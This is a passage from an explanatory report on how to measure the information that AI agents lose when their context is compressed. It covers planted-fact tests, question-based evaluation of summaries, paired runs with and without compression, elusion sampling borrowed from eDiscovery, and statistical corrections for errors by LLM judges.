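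Woolford and Suzuki were testing their own tool, and all these runs start from one session, which they chose because compaction had derailed it. Some agents that abandoned the plan built reasonable alternatives. The study is therefore better evidence of how agents overlook a gap than of how often they do.

Products already give agents some of this guidance. After compaction, Claude Code gives the model a warning that the summary may be out of date and the location of the full transcript, but then an instruction to continue "as if the break never happened". Woolford and Suzuki suspect, but have not tested, that strong models can cope with this while weaker ones need a plainer warning.

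For the audit log, a plain inventory may be safer than a summary that judges what is routine. The description at the start of this section lists 412 permission grants without commenting on them. An agent investigating how a billing account could edit payment details can see that there are permission records to check.

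## How can the loss in a given system be measured?

A company can measure how much information its own audit agent loses by planting known facts in the data, using the summaries to answer test questions, running the same tasks with and without compression, and checking a sample of what the system discarded. It can't rely on published loss rates, because they depend on the model, the prompt, the data and the length of the history.

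### Three points at which evidence disappears

The survey *Context Compression for LLM Agents* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) classifies failures by the stage at which they begin.

Some failures begin before compression, when the system picks the wrong material or the wrong moment. In the survey's example, an agent logs in to delete some PDF files and receives an access token. The software that selects what to compress discards the token as noise, so every later request fails. Other failures happen during compression. For example, an agent reads one report of a room-temperature superconductor and another of a failed attempt to reproduce it, and the summary turns this inconclusive evidence into a hint that the effect is real. The rest happen after compression, when the information still exists but the agent can't reach it. For example, an agent asked for Microsoft's chief executive in 2024 retrieves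 an outdated note and names Steve Ballmer, although the right page is in its store.

If one run contains several failures, the survey counts the earliest one that caused the others. The first two kinds of failure overlap, because a summariser that omits a token has also misjudged its importance. But the distinction helps with repairs. If a filter removed the permission record of 3 November, the company has to change the filter. If a summary reduced the record to "routine permission changes", the company has to improve the summarising prompt. If the record is in a file that the agent never searched, the agent needs a better description of the file.

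| Test | Wrong decision before compression | Loss during compression | Failed access afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted facts | Yes, if the tester saves the output of each stage | Yes | Only if the task requires the fact |
| Questions about the summary | Shows the gap but not its cause | Yes | No |
| Paired runs | Shows the harm but not its cause | Shows the harm but not its cause | Shows the harm but not its cause |
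| Sample of discarded data | Yes | Only if whole records or lines disappear | No |

### Planting facts and following them

For the audit log, a planted-fact test could work like this:

1. Write 30 records that resemble real evidence, such as a permission that lets an invented account edit payment details. Give each one a value that appears nowhere else and that no model could guess.
2. Add each record to its own copy of the log. Vary its position, how closely its wording matches the question, and whether it carries a label such as "high priority".
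3. Run the system and save the output of every stage: the filtered log, the chunk summaries, the merged report and the agent's answer.
4. Search each output for the planted value and note where it first goes missing.
5. Repeat the runs, because the same prompt can keep a fact once and drop it the next time.

Reading 30 copies of the full log would cost about $1,700 at Claude Fable 5.2's list price. Reading 30 copies of a single day's log, at 240,000 tokens each, would cost about $58. The one-day test gives a best case, because compactors in the ConPact tests kept more instructions when histories were short.

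Thirty planted facts are enough to detect a severe loss, but not a small difference. If 24 of them reach the report, the 95% confidence interval for the true survival rate is 63% to 90%. Comparing positions in the input takes far more planted facts, because with ten per position and eight survivors, the interval is 49% to 94%. ConPact used 750 cases for most of its conditions.

Saving every stage shows where the damage happens. The test of project decisions by Zahn and Chana, for example, allows a survival rate for each round:

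| Compaction | Total shortening | Decisions still correct | Survival in this round |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 9 times | 91% | 91% |
| Second | 17 times | 62% | 68% |
| Third | 31 times | 46% | 74% |

The first compaction removed most of the text and did little harm. The second removed only half of what was left, but about a third of the remaining decisions were no longer correct. A developer who saw only the final 46% might try to improve the first summary, but avoiding a second compaction would help more.

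If the planted item is an instruction, the tester also has to check whether the agent obeys it, and some agents obey by accident. ConPact corrects for this with a measure that Wang and colleagues call effective retention:

effective retention = (c − c₀) / (c₁ − c₀)

Effective retention is (c − c₀) / (c₁ − c₀), where c is the rate of obedience after compaction, c₀ is the rate when nobody gave the instruction, and c₁ is the rate when the instruction comes directly after the summary. In the tool-using agent's histories, the model chose the obedient response 54.4% of the time on average after compaction, 46.1% without any instruction, and 98.4% with the instruction directly after the summary. Effective retention was therefore (54.4 − 46.1) / (98.4 − 46.1), or 16%. The 54.4% rate alone would suggest a loss of about half, because it includes cases where the model would have chosen the obedient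 response without the instruction.

### Questioning the summary

Questions written from the source can cover much more of it than planted facts, which test only what the tester thought to plant. The tester should write the questions before seeing the summary, then have a model answer them three times: with the summary, with the full source, and with neither. In the formula, the score with the full source replaces c₁ and the score with neither replaces c₀. If a model scores 95% with the source, 25% with neither and 60% with the summary, the summary preserved half of what it could have.

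*Rate-distortion Assessment for Hierarchical Content Summarization*, published by researchers at SRI International in November 2026, extends this method to summaries of different lengths. GPT-5.2 cuts a source into segments of at most 200 words and arranges each segment's content in a hierarchy, with main claims at the top and details below. It then writes multiple-choice questions for every level. The models under test summarise the source at increasing lengths, and GPT-4.1-mini answers the questions from each summary. The rate is the number of words in the summary, and the distortion is the share of wrong answers.

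The method also defines an ideal curve. If stating three facts takes 8, 12 and 20 words, a perfect summariser needs 8 words to answer one question, 20 to answer two and 40 to answer all three. The distance between a model's curve and the ideal one shows how many words the model wastes.

The researchers tested summaries of passages of about 5,000 tokens from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension dataset. When summaries were under about 300 words, small models such as GPT-5-nano did about as well as larger ones. Above 500 words, the larger models kept improving while the small ones hardly did. One small model's longer summaries sometimes led to more wrong answers than its shorter ones, possibly because the longer ones contained contradictions or invented details. A developer whose summaries lose too much should therefore plot accuracy against summary length before switching to longer ones.

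However, GPT-5.2 writes the questions from its own condensed version of the source, so a detail dropped as minor gets no question. In the audit log, that detail could easily be the permission record. Drawing some records at random and writing a question about each would reduce this problem.

Questions can also test an agent's memory of its own work. Factory's *Evaluating Context Compression for AI Agents* (2025) compares the company's summaries with those of Anthropic and OpenAI on 36,611 messages from real programming sessions. After each compression, the agent had to recall a fact, list the files it had changed, explain a past decision and plan the next step. GPT-5.2 scored the answers from 0 to 5 without knowing which method had produced them.

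| | Factory | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 3.70 | 3.44 | 3.35 |
| Technical accuracy | 4.04 | 3.74 | 3.43 |
| Knowing which files it had read or changed | 2.45 | 2.33 | 2.19 |
| Following instructions | 4.99 | 4.95 | 4.92 |

The most useful result is that every method scored badly on files, which fits the other evidence that summaries lose exact values. The ranking is less reliable because Factory was testing its own product with questions and criteria it had designed, and its summaries were about twice as long as OpenAI's (1.4% of the original tokens, compared with 0.7%). The overall scores also don't match Factory's description of them as plain averages of six scores. Those averages would be 3.96, 3.77 and 3.72, which keeps the order the same but narrows the gaps. One possible reason is that Factory didn't score every type of question on all six.

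The near-perfect scores for following instructions mostly reflect whether an answer had the requested format. They don't measure whether a rule from early in the session survived. Planting an instruction early in the session would test this.

In CompAct-Bench, Chen and colleagues kept summary lengths similar by having each model revise its summary until it was close to a tenth of the original's length. About 87% of the summaries ended up between 9.7% and 10.3% of that length.

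### Running the same tasks with and without compression

To test whether the lost details change the results, the company needs tasks with known answers, such as past investigations. It runs each task several times with the full history and several times with compression, keeping the model, tools and step limit the same. The full audit log is too long to run uncompressed, but a log of 6,000 records fits, and the company can set the software to compress it as though the window were smaller.

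Restarting from a saved point, as Woolford and Suzuki did, is cheaper than running whole tasks and gives a cleaner comparison. They planned 35 runs per method, enough for an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 40% and 70%. Detecting a drop from 80% to 75% by the same standard would take nearly 900 runs per method. Few companies will pay for that many, and a small test that finds no difference mainly rules out large losses.

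Task selection can also make a loss appear where there is none. CompAct-Bench keeps only tasks that the agent solves in three runs out of three, but later failures on those tasks may not be due to compression. A task that the agent solves 80% of the time has a 51% chance of passing this filter, and it will still fail one run in five afterwards. Anyone who copies the design should run the uncompressed version again after choosing the tasks. Woolford and Suzuki's 15 runs without compaction served this purpose.

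The company should then compare the results task by task, as in the software repairs described earlier, where truncation lost 14 tasks and gained three. If truncation made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur only about 1.3% of the time. A split of eight to seven would not be evidence that truncation made a difference.

Recording how each run failed is also useful. In CompAct-Bench, about 92% of the failed searches and failed repairs ran out of steps. Failed runs whose summaries had omitted something critical repeated finished work 18 percentage points more often than other failed runs.

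Paired runs detect all three kinds of failure but don't identify the cause. One way to find it is to add the missing fact to the summary and rerun the task. If the agent now succeeds, the omission mattered, but if it still fails, something else is causing the failure, perhaps how the agent uses the information it has. In 8% of the CompAct-Bench searches, the compacted text already contained the answer, yet the agent completed only 60% of these tasks, compared with 42% of the rest.

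### Sampling what the system discarded

Lawyers have a standard check for discarded material, the elusion test. In American lawsuits, each side has to hand over relevant documents, which it usually finds with keywords or a trained model. The documents this search leaves behind are called the null set. Reviewers read a random sample of the null set, and the share that is relevant is the elusion rate.

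Courts sometimes order such tests. The opinion in Deal Genius v. O2COOL (2023), on FindLaw, describes an order for Deal Genius to sample the emails that its searches had missed or its reviewers had rejected, hand over any relevant ones, and disclose the sizes of the null set and the sample. In City of Rockford v. Mallinckrodt, the judge required a sample with 95% confidence and a 2% margin of error, according to Hunton Andrews Kurth's *Don't Be Afraid of the Known Unknown* (2018). That standard leads to a sample of 2,399 documents, and *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) notes an "odd fixation" on this number in the field. A 2% margin is too coarse for rare evidence, since 2% of 40,000 records is 800.

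The filter on payment accounts in the audit example discarded 40,000 records. Suppose someone checks 1,500 of these at random and finds nothing relevant. If a share p of the discarded records were relevant, the chance of this result would be about (1 − p)¹⁵⁰⁰. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/1,500, or 0.2%. The 95% upper limit is therefore 0.2% of 40,000, or 80 missed records. Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues recommend the same shortcut in *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review*. They call it the Rule of Three, and it sets the upper limit on the relevant share at 3/n after a sample of n with no hits.

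Eighty is no comfort when the whole case depends on three records. If the filter had discarded all three, the chance that the sample contained at least one would be

1 − (1 − 1,500/40,000)³ = 0.11

The actual filter removed only the permission record, and the chance of drawing that one is 3.75%. For a 95% chance of drawing it, the company would have to check 38,000 of the 40,000 records.

A review can also have a low elusion rate but poor recall. In an example from Ahmadia and colleagues, a collection of 500,000 documents contains about 10,000 relevant ones. A sample of 1,500 discarded documents includes ten relevant ones, an elusion rate of 0.67%. At that rate, the review missed about 3,300 relevant documents, a third of the total. Estimated recall is 67%, with a range of 41% to 83% that assumes the 10,000 is exact. In the audit log, losing the permission record removes a third of the evidence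 but gives an elusion rate of only 0.0025%.

*Probably Reasonable Search in eDiscovery* (2022) estimates that even at 50% recall, there is less than a 5% chance that the missed documents contain a topic absent from the ones found. That is plausible for business emails, where people discuss the same matter repeatedly. If a search has a 50% chance of finding each document, it misses all five documents on a topic only 3% of the time. But it misses a topic half the time when only one document covers it, and the log records the permission only once.

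Random sampling is therefore a good test for common mistakes. If a renamed field had made the filter discard 2,000 relevant records, a sample of 1,500 would contain about 75 of them. For rare evidence, sampling by type works better. The description of the log lists 412 permission grants, and reading them all would take about 49,000 tokens and cost 40 cents. Taking a few records from each type of action would also cover types that nobody suspected, though it could still miss the one relevant grant.

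The reviewers who check the sample must also be able to recognise relevant records. Ahmadia and colleagues recommend that reviewers first judge each document without knowing what the system decided, then reconsider any disagreements and log every change. They also advise against checking a system on the data used to tune it.

### Reviews by language models, and disagreement among experts

A comparison of recall can mislead if the systems' results are measured at different stages of review. A law firm reported that aiR, a generative AI tool from the company Relativity, found 88% of the relevant documents in one collection, while Relativity's older machine-learning tool found 64%. Cormack and Grossman (2026), in *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery*, reanalysed the data and found that junior lawyers had screened the older tool's selections and removed many of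 them, but nobody had screened aiR's. When both tools' selections were screened, aiR found 59.5% and the older tool 64%; without screening, aiR found 88% and the older tool 97%.

The 97% is not impressive either, since the older tool had selected 34,409 of the 45,004 documents. All these figures also depend on 73 relevant documents in an expert's sample of 1,000, so aiR's true recall could be from 78% to 94%. Both sides of the debate have an interest in the outcome. Cormack and Grossman favour learning methods they developed themselves, and *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review* has five authors, three of whom work for Relativity.

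Disagreement about what is relevant is a bigger problem. The junior lawyers rejected 34% of the documents that the expert accepted, and the expert rejected 61% of those that they accepted. One archivist judged the same documents twice, and of those he marked in at least one round, he marked only 60% to 81% in both, depending on the category. If the person checking the audit sample recognises 66% of relevant records, a sample of 1,500 with no hits allows for about 120 missed records instead of 80.

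### Errors of the model that judges

Testers often use a language model to decide whether a fact survived, and its mistakes can distort the result. Suppose that only 5% of planted facts survive and that the model is right 95% of the time, whether a fact is present or missing. It will count most of the surviving facts, but it will also wrongly count 5% of the missing ones, which are far more numerous. The reported survival rate will be 9.5%, almost twice the true rate.

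*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives a correction:

true rate ≈ (reported rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Sensitivity is the share of surviving facts that the judge marks as present, and specificity is the share of missing facts that it marks as missing. In the example, (0.095 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.95 − 1) gives the true 5%. The tester estimates both by having people label some of the same cases.

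*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when this labelled set is small, and that it can be biased when the labelled cases differ from those in the test. A tester who compares two compression methods should therefore label summaries from both. The ConPact judge agreed perfectly with a person on only 50 cases, so by the Rule of Three, its error rate could still be as high as 6%, which is more than some of the survival rates ConPact reported. More reassuringly, when the compactor kept only the last five turns of a research session or chat, and the instruction was almost certainly gone, the judge found it in none of the 750 cases from either source.

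A judge also needs the original facts. Factory gave its judge the compacted history but included the correct answer only "when available". Without that answer, a judge can't penalise a response for omitting a fact the summary had already lost.

Woolford and Suzuki took more precautions. They removed words that could reveal the compression method and shuffled the files, then had three separate instances of Claude Opus score each run. Four other models later scored the same files, and three of them reproduced every main result. Exact values, such as the session number 9f3c-71ab, don't need a judge, because a text search can show whether they are still there.
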